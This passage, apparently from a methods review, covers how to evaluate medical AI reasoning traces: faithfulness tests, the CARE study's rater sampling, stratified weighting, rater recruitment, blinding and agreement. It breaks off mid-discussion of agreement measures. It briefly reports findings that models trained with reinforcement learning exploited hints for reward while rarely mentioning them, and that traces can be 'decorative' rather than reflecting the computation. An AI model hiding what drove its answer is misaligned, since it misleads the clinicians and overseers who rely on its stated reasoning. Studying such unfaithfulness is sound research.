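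Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the traces of 14 models on medical multiple-choice questions by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, replacing important words and inserting filler. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the models it was no more than 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy can stay the same even when answers change, if as many become wrong as become right. But across nine of the models, asking for step-by-step reasoning also gave no general advantage over asking for the answer directly.

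Xu and colleagues then edited the questions. In one that asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose traces they could examine, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant wording of the trace. The unchanged answers are not necessarily errors, because two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The unchanged wording is more worrying, although a rater who carefully compared the trace with the question could notice the mismatch.

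Most of these models were small, and they still had the question when the researchers edited the trace, so they could solve it again. Medical image models have given a different result. In *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), editing one attribute in the stated reasoning of two such models changed 32.5% and 46.0% of answers that had been correct. For one of the models, the edit had much more effect when the altered claim was in the model's own reasoning than when the researchers put it in a new prompt.

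The results of deleting evidence from the question are harder to interpret, because an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the deleted evidence. Afolabi and colleagues had their models quote the part of the question behind each step, then blanked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in the white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A doctor who relied on all four signs could still make the diagnosis without the silver hair.

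### Which text the raters can obtain

Researchers may not have access to the text they most need to judge. A reasoning model can produce a long working text, or trace, before it replies, and the reply may contain a separate, shorter explanation. The model's provider may share the trace in full, share a summary or withhold it. Wu and colleagues could not calculate reasoning recall for OpenAI's o3 in 2025 because developers could not obtain its full trace. Asking o3 to write out its reasoning in the reply would have produced a new text, not the one it had used to reach its diagnosis.

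Results can depend heavily on which text the raters read. In Young's study, a keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but in only about 28.6% of the replies. Raters who saw only the replies would miss most of the acknowledgments. Researchers can usually save an open-weight model's working text themselves, but access to a proprietary model's working text depends on the developer and can change between versions. A study should therefore report whether its raters read the full working text, a summary or the explanation in the reply.

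### CARE's regions and its written reasoning

The outlined regions in a CARE trace are better evidence of how the model reached its answer than the written reasoning is, because the answering model receives them as inputs. Du and colleagues also tested how changing or removing the regions affects accuracy. When they replaced their outlining model with a general-purpose one, BiomedParse, CARE's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 74.1%. In versions without a coordinator, accuracy was 72.4% with no visual evidence and 74.9% with all three kinds. The regions therefore affect the answers on average, but in any single case the model could still ignore the crop and answer from the whole image, which it also receives.

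The written reasoning is less trustworthy, because the training reward didn't depend on whether it was true. Du and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a length bonus that reached its maximum of 0.25 at a length of 200. This training can still make the reasoning useful, because steps that lead to the correct answer also increase the reward. But a model that can already produce the answer without such steps gets the same bonus for padding.

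Adding the length reward raised average accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on the three test sets related to CARE's training data, but by only 0.4 points on the fourth. Longer reasoning is not a sign of faithfulness. In the Anthropic tests, according to Young, unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

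The coordinator can also correct reasoning that disagrees with the answer. Suppose the answering model describes fluid on the right but answers "left", which is correct. GPT-5 could rewrite the reasoning to describe the blunt left angle. The rater would then read GPT-5's justification for an answer that the other model had already given. That justification could be sound, but it would not show how the answering model reached "left".

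Such repairs may have been uncommon among the cases the raters saw. GPT-5 changed a wrong answer to a right one in 4.84% of cases, and CARE's final accuracy was 77.54%, so about 6% of its correct answers came from a correction. If the four test sets were equally represented, about two of the 35 cases would include such a correction. This estimate excludes cases where GPT-5 rewrote the reasoning but kept the answer. Raters can judge a repaired trace properly only if they see the original text next to the correction. The study should also report how many traces the coordinator changed.

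Du and colleagues could test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning without recruiting raters. They could change "left" to "right" in the answering model's reasoning just before it gives its answer, and count how often the answer changes to match. They could also move the outline to the opposite lung, although a model that kept its answer might be correctly relying on the full image rather than a bad outline.

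### When an unfaithful trace is still useful

A clinician can sometimes use a sound trace to check an answer even if the model reached it another way. Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, but note that such a trace may still help a reader audit the answer. If the trace describes a blunt left angle and a sharp right one, the clinician can look for both in the image. If they are there, they are good evidence for fluid on the left, whether or not the model used them.

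A trace is comparable to a proof only when the reader can check every step and the steps establish the answer. In medicine, the evidence usually favours one diagnosis over others without proving it. A trace written to defend an answer can list true findings that support it and leave out those against it. Checking the listed findings will not reveal the missing ones, so the clinician must also examine the image or record independently, which takes some of the time the trace was meant to save.

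A sound but unfaithful trace also does little to predict how the model will behave with the next patient. A model that followed a colleague's correct note may also follow an incorrect one, as the three models often did with Afolabi and colleagues' hints. A developer who read only the sound trace would think the model was examining the angles of the lungs and would have no reason to test how it handles notes.

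Barez and colleagues examined 35 medical AI papers that used chain-of-thought. In 14 of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the trace reflecting the model's actual computation. They recommend that researchers who claim a trace reflects this computation test its faithfulness and report the results, while continuing to use traces for communication and monitoring.

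## Which cases are judged

In CARE's human evaluation, the raters saw only cases with correct final answers. The pass rate of 82.14% therefore estimates how often they would accept CARE's reasoning when its answer is right, or

P(accepted | correct),

where the vertical bar means "given that the answer is". It does not estimate how often they would accept a trace for any question a user might ask.

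The pass rate among all traces can be lower or higher than the rate among traces behind correct answers. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and raters accept 60 of the 80 traces behind correct answers, a pass rate of 75%. If they also accept 4 of the 20 traces behind wrong answers, the overall pass rate is 64%. If they accept 18 of those 20, it is 78%.

### Why researchers leave out wrong answers

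Restricting the sample to correct answers separates the quality of the reasoning from accuracy. Raters who know an answer is wrong will probably fail its trace, even if most of the steps are good. Two systems might both have traces that pass 80% of the time when the answer is right and never when it is wrong. If one system is 90% accurate and the other 70%, their pass rates over all cases are 72% and 56%. That gap comes entirely from accuracy, which the researchers have already measured.

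The disadvantage is that raters never see persuasive traces that lead to wrong answers. *CURE-Med* (2026), which tested models on open-ended medical questions, describes the most common failure as a fluent, well-structured response with incorrect clinical reasoning.

Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, measured how much fluency and correctness can differ. Clinicians chose 40 rare cases and prepared five versions of each, from the full description to one without the main diagnostic clues. Physicians then scored the models' traces from 0 to 1 on seven qualities. As clues were removed, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 95.0% to 32.5%. In the versions with the fewest clues, the average score for diagnostic precision was 0.453, but GPT-4o-mini scored 0.881 for communication.

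Such traces can fool a judge. Ajmal M. and colleagues gave four AI models the correct diagnoses and 142 outputs that the physicians had scored as failures. The strictest model, GPT-4o-mini, gave passing scores to 47.9% of the outputs. Physicians might do much better than these small models, but researchers can only find out by including wrong answers in a study.

A sample of correct answers also leaves out good reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. In one *CLExEval* case, the trace contained clues pointing to the correct diagnosis, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but the final answer placed the blockage in the first part of the intestine. A developer would want to see that trace because the error may lie in the last step.

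### From correct answers to all answers

Readers can combine CARE's pass rate with its accuracy to estimate how often it gives a right answer with an acceptable trace:

P(correct and accepted) = P(correct) × P(accepted | correct).

With GPT-5 as coordinator this is 0.775 × 0.821, or about 64%. With GPT-4o it is 0.733 × 0.739, or about 54%. The same figures divide all of CARE's answers into three groups:

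| Coordinator | Right answer, trace accepted | Right answer, trace rejected | Wrong answer, trace not judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 19.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 63.7% | 13.8% | 22.5% |

Multiplying by accuracy matters more when accuracy is low. In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to investigate rare diseases by questioning a simulated patient and ordering tests. Physicians reviewed 200 of its investigations, all with diagnoses already scored as correct, and gave 83.0% of them at least 4 out of 5 for grounding, which is close to CARE's pass rate. But the model diagnosed only 37.1% of 2,500 cases correctly, so the estimated share with both a correct diagnosis and good grounding is 0.371 × 0.830, or about 31%. The two tasks are too different to conclude that CARE is the better system, but the comparison shows that one system can succeed twice as often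 as another when both have pass rates above 80%.

The unjudged group in the table matters most to a clinician, who does not know in advance which answers are right. Out of 1,000 questions, CARE with GPT-5 would answer about 775 correctly, and raters would accept about 637 of those traces. The value of their approval also depends on how many of the 225 traces behind wrong answers they would accept, which the published pass rate does not show. If they accepted 20% of them, 93% of all accepted traces would lead to right answers. At 60%, the figure would be 83%. At 82%, the same rate as for right answers, it would be 77.5%, which is CARE's accuracy before anyone reads a trace.

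### Whether the 35 cases represent the rest

The estimate of 64% assumes that the 35 sampled cases represent all the questions CARE answers correctly. This is doubtful because the four test sets differ widely. CARE's accuracy is 97.97% on OmniMedVQA, 83.11% on SLAKE, 68.29% on VQA-RAD and 60.80% on VQA-Med-2019. The overall accuracy of 77.54% is the plain average of these, so each set counts equally even though the OmniMedVQA test set alone has 3,000 questions.

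A random draw from all the correct answers would not weight the sets equally. If each of the other three sets had 500 questions, about 26 of the 35 cases would come from OmniMedVQA, but matching the weights in the accuracy figure would require only 11. Du and colleagues do not report how many cases they took from each set.

This would matter if raters accepted traces from one set more readily. OmniMedVQA contains only closed-ended questions, and CARE trained on other questions from the same collection. Suppose raters accepted 90% of the traces for correct answers on OmniMedVQA and 65% of those on the other sets. The expected pass rate would be 84% for a sample with 26 OmniMedVQA cases and 73% for one with 11. The estimated share of questions with both a right answer and an accepted trace would be 65% and 57%, respectively.

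It is also unclear which version of CARE had to answer a case correctly for it to enter the sample. If only the GPT-5 version did, some of the GPT-4o traces would have ended in wrong answers. Given the two accuracies, the GPT-4o version must have been wrong on at least 5% of the questions that the GPT-5 version got right. If it was wrong on 10% of them and raters rejected all of those traces, its pass rate would be 0.90 × 82.14%, or 73.9%, which is about the same as the published baseline of 73.94%, even if its reasoning behind right answers was as good as the GPT-5 version's.

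This is only one possible explanation of the 8.2-point gap. Du and colleagues may instead have used cases that both versions answered correctly, as *MedGuideX* did with its two systems, or drawn a separate sample for each version. Readers need to know which, because under the first explanation, a difference in accuracy could show up as a difference in reasoning.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

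Several studies have found that correct answers often come with flawed reasoning. An early one is *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model long since replaced, on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s online quiz. Each question shows a medical image and offers five possible answers.

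The researchers asked GPT-4V to write its rationale in three sections: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning that used both. Nine physicians, each responsible for one specialty, compared the sections with the journal's official answer and explanation. They marked each section correct, partially correct or incorrect, and had to give a reason for any mark other than correct.

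GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time. The physicians scored 77.8% without reference materials, which was not significantly different, and 95.2% with them. Among GPT-4V's correct choices, however, 35.5% had a flaw in at least one section of the rationale:

| Section of the rationale | Share of correct choices with a flaw |
|---|---|
| Image description | 27.2% |
| Medical knowledge | 8.9% |
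| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% |

The three percentages add up to more than 35.5% because some rationales had flaws in more than one section. In one example, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis from several pieces of evidence but did not recognize that two skin lesions, shown at different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right answer but gave no sound reason to rule out another pupil disorder that also fitted the finding.

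GPT-4V gave a right answer with no flaw in its rationale for about 53% of the questions (0.816 × 0.645). Physicians found flaws in 35.5% of the rationales behind its right answers, while CARE's raters rejected about 18% of the traces behind right answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because physicians who mark three sections separately, and can call a section partially correct, have more opportunities to record a flaw than raters who give one verdict on a whole trace.

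Newer systems have the problem too, though the best have it less often. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of 16 AI agents on patient records that Scale Labs reported. The test uses 750 cases based on real hospital records. An agent has to search a patient's record and answer a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or decline to decide because data are missing or the evidence is ambiguous.

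For each type of question, clinicians wrote a list of prohibited shortcuts, such as treating the time someone ordered a procedure as the time it took place. The paper's "defect-free accuracy" counts an answer only if it is correct and the agent took none of these shortcuts. This corresponds to the product calculated above for CARE, but Chatrath and colleagues measured it directly by scoring the investigation in every case, including those with wrong answers.

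GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 76.1% and a defect-free accuracy of 71.3%, so about one in sixteen of its correct answers involved a shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were 72.7% and 57.9%, so about one in five of its correct answers did. Gemini ranked seventh of the 16 systems by accuracy and twelfth by defect-free accuracy.

These results depend heavily on AI judges. Three models supplied the reference answers, although clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 they checked. GPT-5.5, one of the systems under test, also looked for the shortcuts. A panel of five AI judges graded the same investigations and disagreed noticeably on 16% of the criteria.

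In one case, judging only correct answers would have excluded both a dangerous shortcut and the best piece of reasoning. A patient with liver disease had confusion and fluid in the abdomen, but the record contained no test of the fluid for infection. The right answer was that data were missing. Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no anyway, and seven of them claimed that infection had been ruled out. Only GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out that the patient should have had the test, yet it still answered no. The three systems that answered correctly completed none of the required steps, and their poorly documented investigations would have been the only ones judged.

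### Choosing cases by difficulty, image type and outcome

Researchers can control the mix of cases with a stratified sample. They divide the available cases into groups, called strata, and draw a chosen number at random from each. This ensures that a small study includes uncommon cases. In a simple random sample of 35, a condition that makes up 3% of a hospital's work would appear about once on average, and often not at all.

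Chatrath and colleagues drew 30 cases for each of 25 types of question, with a deliberate balance of likely yes, no and undecidable answers. They warn that the resulting mix does not show how common these outcomes are in practice. To estimate a rate for a real population, researchers have to weight each stratum by its share of that population:

pass rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …,

where each *w* is a stratum's share of the intended population and each *p* is the pass rate within it.

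Here is an invented example with 20 traces for each kind of image and two hospitals that might use the system:

| Image type | Traces accepted | Share of work, general hospital | Share of work, neurology centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 18 of 20 (90%) | 60% | 10% |
| CT | 15 of 20 (75%) | 30% | 20% |
| Brain MRI | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10% | 70% |

The unweighted pass rate is 45 out of 60, or 75%. The weighted rate is 82.5% for the general hospital and 66% for the neurology centre. A study that used only chest X-rays, because they are common and easy to obtain, would report 90%, which is too high for either site.

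Researchers can use the same method to add wrong answers back into an evaluation. For a system that is 77.5% accurate, they could sample 30 right and 30 wrong answers. If raters accepted the reasoning for 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the unweighted pass rate would be 60%, and the rate weighted by the system's accuracy would be 71%. Reporting the two groups separately would also keep the assessment of reasoning separate from accuracy.

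Common and easy cases tend to raise a pass rate because systems handle them better. Most of the direct evidence concerns accuracy. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, the average accuracy of the 16 systems ranged by task from 37.1% on a pneumonia severity score to 91.7% on whether end-of-life care matched the patient's goals. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* cites GPT-4V accuracies of 16% to 49% on challenging radiology cases. Reasoning probably follows a similar pattern, since Ajmal M. and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between how well a trace justified its diagnosis and how accurate the diagnosis was.

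Keeping only the questions a model answered correctly can make a sample easier. For CARE with GPT-5, this removes 2% of the OmniMedVQA questions but 39% of those in VQA-Med-2019.

Difficulty also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the system under test. Jin and colleagues used the share of the quiz's users who had answered each question correctly, and divided the questions into three equal groups: 28% to 44% correct, 44% to 56%, and 56% to 88%. A study without such data could ask clinicians to rate each case's difficulty before anyone sees the traces.

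Weighting cannot correct for a stratum with no cases, such as wrong answers in CARE's evaluation, and a stratum with two or three cases gives a very uncertain rate. Three levels of difficulty, four kinds of image and two outcomes already make 24 strata, so researchers with 35 cases have to choose the divisions that matter most.

Raters can also differ between strata. Jin and colleagues used one physician per specialty, and the physicians who answered more questions correctly themselves tended to find more hidden flaws (rank correlation 0.917). A specialty with a high pass rate may therefore have had better rationales or a less observant rater. To tell which, some raters would have to judge cases from more than one stratum.

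## Who judges: recruiting, training and reporting expert raters

Recruitment should start with what raters need to know to judge the traces. For example, a rater who can't see that the left angle on a chest X-ray is blunt can't tell whether a trace's statement about it is grounded or invented.

### What a chest X-ray trace demands

To judge a trace about fluid in the chest, a rater needs four kinds of knowledge:

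- anatomy, including the convention that the patient's left side appears on the right of the picture
- image reading, to recognize a blunt angle and distinguish it from an effect of poor exposure or positioning
- disease knowledge, such as the fact that old scarring can blunt the angle too
- the limits of the image: a small amount of fluid may not show, and if the patient was lying down, fluid can spread behind the lung and leave the angle sharp.

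The table gives reasonable expectations for five groups of possible raters, though individuals vary a good deal.

| Group | Usually able to judge | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | Anatomy, general statements about disease | Subtle findings and the limits of the image, especially in the early years |
| Residents (doctors training in a specialty) | Disease knowledge; in radiology, image reading too | Image reading, for those outside radiology |
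| General physicians | Whether a conclusion makes clinical sense | Subtle findings |
| Specialists | All four kinds of knowledge within their field | Organs and image types outside their field |
| Researchers with doctorates | Their own subject, such as how outlining software fails | Disease knowledge and clinical image reading, unless they also trained in medicine |

CARE's test sets cover more than ten image types, so some cases would fall outside even an experienced chest radiologist's field.

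### Seniority and skill

Training in the right specialty can matter more than seniority. *Family medicine residents' skill levels in emergency chest X-ray interpretation* compared 205 physicians on the same ten images. Radiology residents were 90.5% accurate. Medical interns, the most junior group, scored 61.9%, slightly more than general practitioners (59.0%) and family medicine residents (58.0%). Fewer than half of all the physicians correctly interpreted an X-ray showing pneumonia in the lower left lung. These physicians had to find the abnormality themselves, whereas a rater can read in the trace what to look for and where. That could make the task easier, but could also lead an unsure rater to see what the trace describes.

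Medical students often doubt their ability to read these images. In *Diagnostic radiology training for medical students*, a survey of about 880 students in Brazil, 26.3% were not confident in evaluating fluid around the lung, and 45.2% in evaluating the position of lines and tubes. Confidence rose during the students' internship, and although confidence is not the same as skill, this is one reason to report a student rater's year of study.

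There is less evidence about AI output. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians' average scores for medical accuracy were 4.03 out of 5 for ChatGPT, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. The laypeople's scores for trustworthiness were closer together, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83, and they found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand. A lay panel could therefore have missed a difference in accuracy that the physicians noticed. However, the two groups rated different qualities, and the laypeople's scores for how actionable the advice was did differ clearly between models (4.36 to 3.65). The researchers excluded medical students from both groups because it was unclear whether they counted as experts.

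Senior raters can also disagree with one another, so they still need clear questions. *CDTD-Agent* used 30 senior clinicians, most with more than ten years of experience, to score treatment plans for a patient with diabetes. Agreement between individual clinicians ranged from 0.045 to 0.771 (1 is perfect agreement), depending on which quality they were scoring.

### CARE's unclear panel

Du and colleagues describe their nine raters both as medical students and as people with or working towards a PhD or MD. These descriptions could refer to quite different panels.

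If all nine raters were ordinary medical students, the 82.14% pass rate measures how often students accepted CARE's reasoning. They could probably have caught false statements about anatomy or common diseases, but many would have had trouble checking a subtle finding in a brain MRI.

If the second description is accurate, the panel could have included both a qualified radiologist and a doctoral student who writes imaging software and has never studied disease. The pass rate would combine very different kinds of judgment. For example, if six medically trained raters accepted 75% of the traces and three software researchers accepted 96%, the overall rate would be 82%, though a hospital would be more interested in the 75%.

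Both descriptions can be true only if every rater was studying medicine at the time, perhaps alongside or after a doctorate. In that case, the second description would make the panel sound more qualified than it was.

Du and colleagues leave work with clinically experienced experts for later, so the nine raters probably had little clinical experience under any of these readings. A table listing each rater's degree, field, stage of training and clinical experience would have resolved the question.

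### Choosing the raters

Eligibility criteria should be specific enough for someone to check, such as "licensed radiologist who reads chest X-rays every week" rather than "medical expert". Researchers can confirm a licence in a public register and a student's status through the university.

Proof of expertise matters most when researchers recruit strangers online. *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers had little control over the raters' reading age or language ability, so they collected seven judgments on each of 2,995 sentences. Repeated judgments help average out careless mistakes, but they don't make up for missing knowledge. Seven people who don't know that fluid can go unseen behind the lung will probably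 all miss an error that depends on that fact.

The right rater also depends on the property being judged. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, found studies in which clinicians scored how comprehensible or empathetic a text was. Patients are better placed to judge whether they would understand it.

A qualifying test checks skill directly. Suppose candidates judge 20 traces, ten sound and ten with an error that the researchers planted, such as naming the wrong side of the chest or omitting an alternative diagnosis. A candidate who accepts every trace scores 10 out of 20, and so does one who rejects every trace. The researchers should therefore set a separate pass mark for each half, such as eight out of ten.

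The evidence for such a test is indirect. The X-ray results suggest that a medical degree is a poor guide to how well someone reads images. In Jin and colleagues' study of GPT-4V, the physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly tended to find more flaws in the model's rationales. But the test favours people who are good at spotting the kinds of error the researchers thought of.

Raters should also be independent of the developers, whose employees or students may want the system to do well. Independence can be hard to establish from a paper. For example, in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), the company John Snow Labs compared its own medical models with GPT-4o. The researchers describe the doctors as "externally hired" in one place, as "employees of our organization" in another, and later as contractors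 who had worked with the company before. They list three doctors but elsewhere mention four medical professionals.

When these doctors compared clinical summaries for factuality, they preferred the company's small model in 47% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 25%. They did not know which model wrote each summary, so their ties to the company may have had no effect. Kocaman and colleagues still recommend fully independent audit teams for future work. CARE's raters had no prior knowledge of the project, but that could also be true of a researcher's own student. Du and colleagues do not say whether or how the raters were connected to them.

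Pay and time need planning together. If a rater judges 35 cases for two versions of a system and spends four minutes on each trace, the work takes four hours and 40 minutes. Volunteers may rush the last hour. Unlike an hourly rate, payment per trace rewards speed. Neither should depend on the verdicts. The website can also record the time spent on each trace. A verdict after ten seconds on a 400-word trace is suspect, because reading the trace takes well over a minute.

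Afolabi and colleagues paid their raters but do not say how much, and Du and colleagues do not mention pay. No one appears to have measured how pay affects verdicts about medical traces.

### Practice with feedback

Raters can interpret the same instructions differently. Yang and colleagues found this problem in several studies, along with raters who had trouble telling adjacent scores apart and inconsistencies caused by too little training. To address this, raters can judge five to ten practice traces and then compare their verdicts with explained answers. If several raters misread the same rule, the researchers can rewrite it before the real judging starts.

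Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, used a preliminary round to develop their scoring criteria. In that round, eleven physicians evaluated clinical case analyses written by doctors and by AI models. The researchers then recruited 37 physicians with different levels of expertise for the main evaluation.

Feedback can also bias raters by teaching them to like what the developers like. The practice traces should therefore include good and bad examples from both systems, and the explanations should refer to the written rules. None of these traces should appear in the final sample.

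### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

A rater who knows which system is new may expect it to be better. Hiding the source, known as blinding, prevents that expectation from influencing the verdict. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of AI models for medical reasoning, recommends blinding when comparing AI systems with each other or with human experts.

Hiding a model's identity from raters takes more than removing its name. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, the researchers also removed metadata and formatting and put every response in the same font and layout. None of the three cancer specialists reported recognizing a model. *Use of Open-Source Large Language Models for Automatic Synthesis* labelled summaries of patients' imaging records A, B and C, one letter per model. That was adequate because each doctor saw only one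 or two patients. Over 35 cases, a rater could form an opinion of "system A", so a longer study needs new labels for every case.

Blinding would be difficult in a study like CARE's. GPT-4o and GPT-5 have different writing styles, and GPT-4o called the specialized models slightly more often. Researchers can't remove those differences without changing the text they want to evaluate. But they can ask raters afterwards to guess which version produced each trace. If blinding worked, about half the guesses should be right. A rater who got 50 out of 70 right would probably have learned to recognize the versions. Asking for guesses is a stronger check than waiting for raters to report their suspicions.

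The second trace on a case is easier to judge than the first because the rater has already studied the image. If the new system's trace always came second, raters might find more of its errors, or accept more of its statements because those statements had become familiar. Researchers should randomize which trace comes first for each case and rater, and preferably put other cases between the two. Kocaman and colleagues shuffled the responses to each question, partly to stop the doctors from memorizing a model's style.

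### Settling disagreements

When raters disagree about a trace, researchers need a rule for combining their verdicts. They should choose it before judging starts, because otherwise they can pick the rule that gives the most flattering pass rate, even without meaning to. In the example in the first section, the same 12 verdicts gave a pass rate of 50%, 67% or 75%, depending on the rule.

In *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson’s disease tasks* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2026), two specialists in movement disorders independently scored 1,800 responses, in random order and without knowing which model had written them. A third specialist settled the disagreements. The first two disagreed on clinical reasoning in about 12% of the responses, so the third had roughly 220 to decide on clinical reasoning alone. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for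 German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used a similar rule for part of its material, with two main raters per question and another physician for cases without a consensus.

Both procedures preserve the raters' original verdicts, which researchers need to calculate agreement. If raters record verdicts only after discussing the trace, their original judgments are lost, and a senior doctor's opinion may sway the others.

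### Fatigue, AI use and ethics review

Judging dozens of traces is tiring. Researchers can limit session length, require breaks and show a few early traces again near the end to see whether the verdicts change. Some changes are normal even in rested raters. When doctors in a study by Kocaman and colleagues repeated their evaluations after two weeks, about 17% of the labels changed.

A tired or busy rater might also paste a trace into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Millions of clinicians already use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Part of the human evaluation would then be an AI evaluation, and the two can give different results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study of real patient cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators.

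Researchers can state a rule on AI use in the instructions, ask raters afterwards whether they used AI without threatening to withhold pay, and make raters mark the part of the image that led them to reject a trace. They can also disable copying on the website. These measures only reduce the problem, because a determined rater could still photograph the screen.

Studies differ in how they handle ethics review. Xie and colleagues and Kocaman and colleagues report that they did not need approval because their studies did not involve human participants. Afolabi and colleagues obtained informed consent from their raters but had no ethics board to apply to, because no institution sponsored the study. Du and colleagues do not mention ethics review in their account of the human evaluation.

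An exemption from ethics review is often reasonable when raters only assess text. But students may find it hard to refuse a request from a professor who grades them, and raters become research subjects if the study measures their skill. Researchers should therefore ask an ethics committee before recruiting, and report its answer even if no review is needed. Patient records and images need separate consideration.

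### How OpenAI recruited at scale

OpenAI's HealthBench, which tests AI responses in conversations about health, involved far more doctors than most evaluations. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. An expert quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* said the physicians covered 26 specialties and 49 languages.

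Unlike CARE's raters, these physicians wrote criteria for judging responses, which an AI model, GPT-4.1, then applied. They wrote about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. OpenAI can therefore test a new model without bringing the physicians back, but the result depends on how well GPT-4.1 applies their criteria.

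The successor, HealthBench Professional, tests work that clinicians do with a chatbot. Three or more physicians reviewed each example, in three phases. As a baseline, Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) also collected answers from physicians whose specialties matched the tasks and who had unlimited time and access to the web. GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, an OpenAI product, scored higher than these physicians and all the other models tested.

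OpenAI organized both tests and develops some of the models that do well on them, so the tests' independence is still in question despite their size. Publishing the HealthBench conversations and criteria helps, because outsiders can examine them. A small team can't recruit 262 physicians, but it can match specialists to cases and have several people review each case.

### What reviews of medical evaluations found

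Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 studies, published between 2018 and early 2024, in which people evaluated language models in healthcare. Most studies had 20 raters or fewer. Studies of systems that support clinical decisions had a median of two raters and 22 outputs, compared with four raters and 48 outputs for patient education. Tam and colleagues suggest that qualified raters are harder to find for clinical decisions, where mistakes can also be most dangerous.

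Studies with expert raters usually recruited them from a single institution. They often described the raters' specialties and experience in detail, but few included the checklist they had given to raters, and it was generally unclear whether the raters had received enough training. Tam and colleagues responded with a framework called QUEST, which sorts the qualities raters should judge into five groups: how good the information is, how well the model understands the question and reasons about it, how it expresses itself, whether it could cause harm, and how much users trust it.

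Newer reviews suggest that panels have stayed small. Yang and colleagues examined 71 studies published up to July 2025:

| Size of panel | Studies |
|---|---|
| One or two raters | 22 |
| Three to five raters | 25 |
| Six or more raters | 21 |
| Not clearly reported | 3 |

*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reviewed research on AI-generated health information for patients and found that panels typically had two to five experts. In 51 of the 71 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Five studies did not define the qualities their raters scored.

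CARE's panel of nine raters was larger than most of these, although a later section covers whether nine is enough. The paper's description of its panel was less typical, since only three of the studies in Yang and colleagues' review left the panel's make-up unclear. However, that review excluded studies mainly about developing a model, and Tam and colleagues excluded systems that work with images, so neither review shows how well papers like CARE usually report their panels.

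### The minimum a paper should state

A paper can report the essentials about its raters in a short table, with more detail on each rater in an appendix. The entries below are invented for a study like CARE's.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of raters, in total and per trace | Nine raters, with three judging each trace |
| Qualifications and experience | Six radiologists with 4 to 15 years of practice; three final-year radiology residents |
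| Recruitment and proof | Invitations through two hospitals; licences checked in the national register |
| Ties to the authors, and pay | No shared employer or supervisor; same hourly rate for everyone |
| Training and testing | Eight practice traces with feedback; 9 of 12 candidates passed the qualifying test |
| What the raters knew | They knew that two AI systems were involved, but not which had written a trace or whether its answer was correct |
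| Order and time | Separate random order for each rater; median of four minutes per trace |
| Rule for disagreements | Majority of three, chosen before judging began |
| Use of AI by raters | Prohibited; one rater reported using a chatbot, and the results appear with and without that rater |
| Ethics review | University committee granted an exemption; all raters gave written consent |

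## How far raters agree, and how many errors they catch

Even well-qualified raters make mistakes. Two raters may give opposite verdicts on the same trace, or a whole panel may accept a trace that contains an error. Comparing the raters' verdicts reveals the disagreements, but not the errors that everyone missed. To count those, researchers need traces they already know to be flawed.

### Measures of agreement

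The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of traces on which two raters give the same verdict:

p_o = (traces both pass + traces both fail) / all traces.

Suppose two raters judge 200 traces and each passes 180 of them, or 90%:

| | Rater 2 passes | Rater 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 passes | 165 | 15 |
| Rater 1 fails | 15 | 5 |

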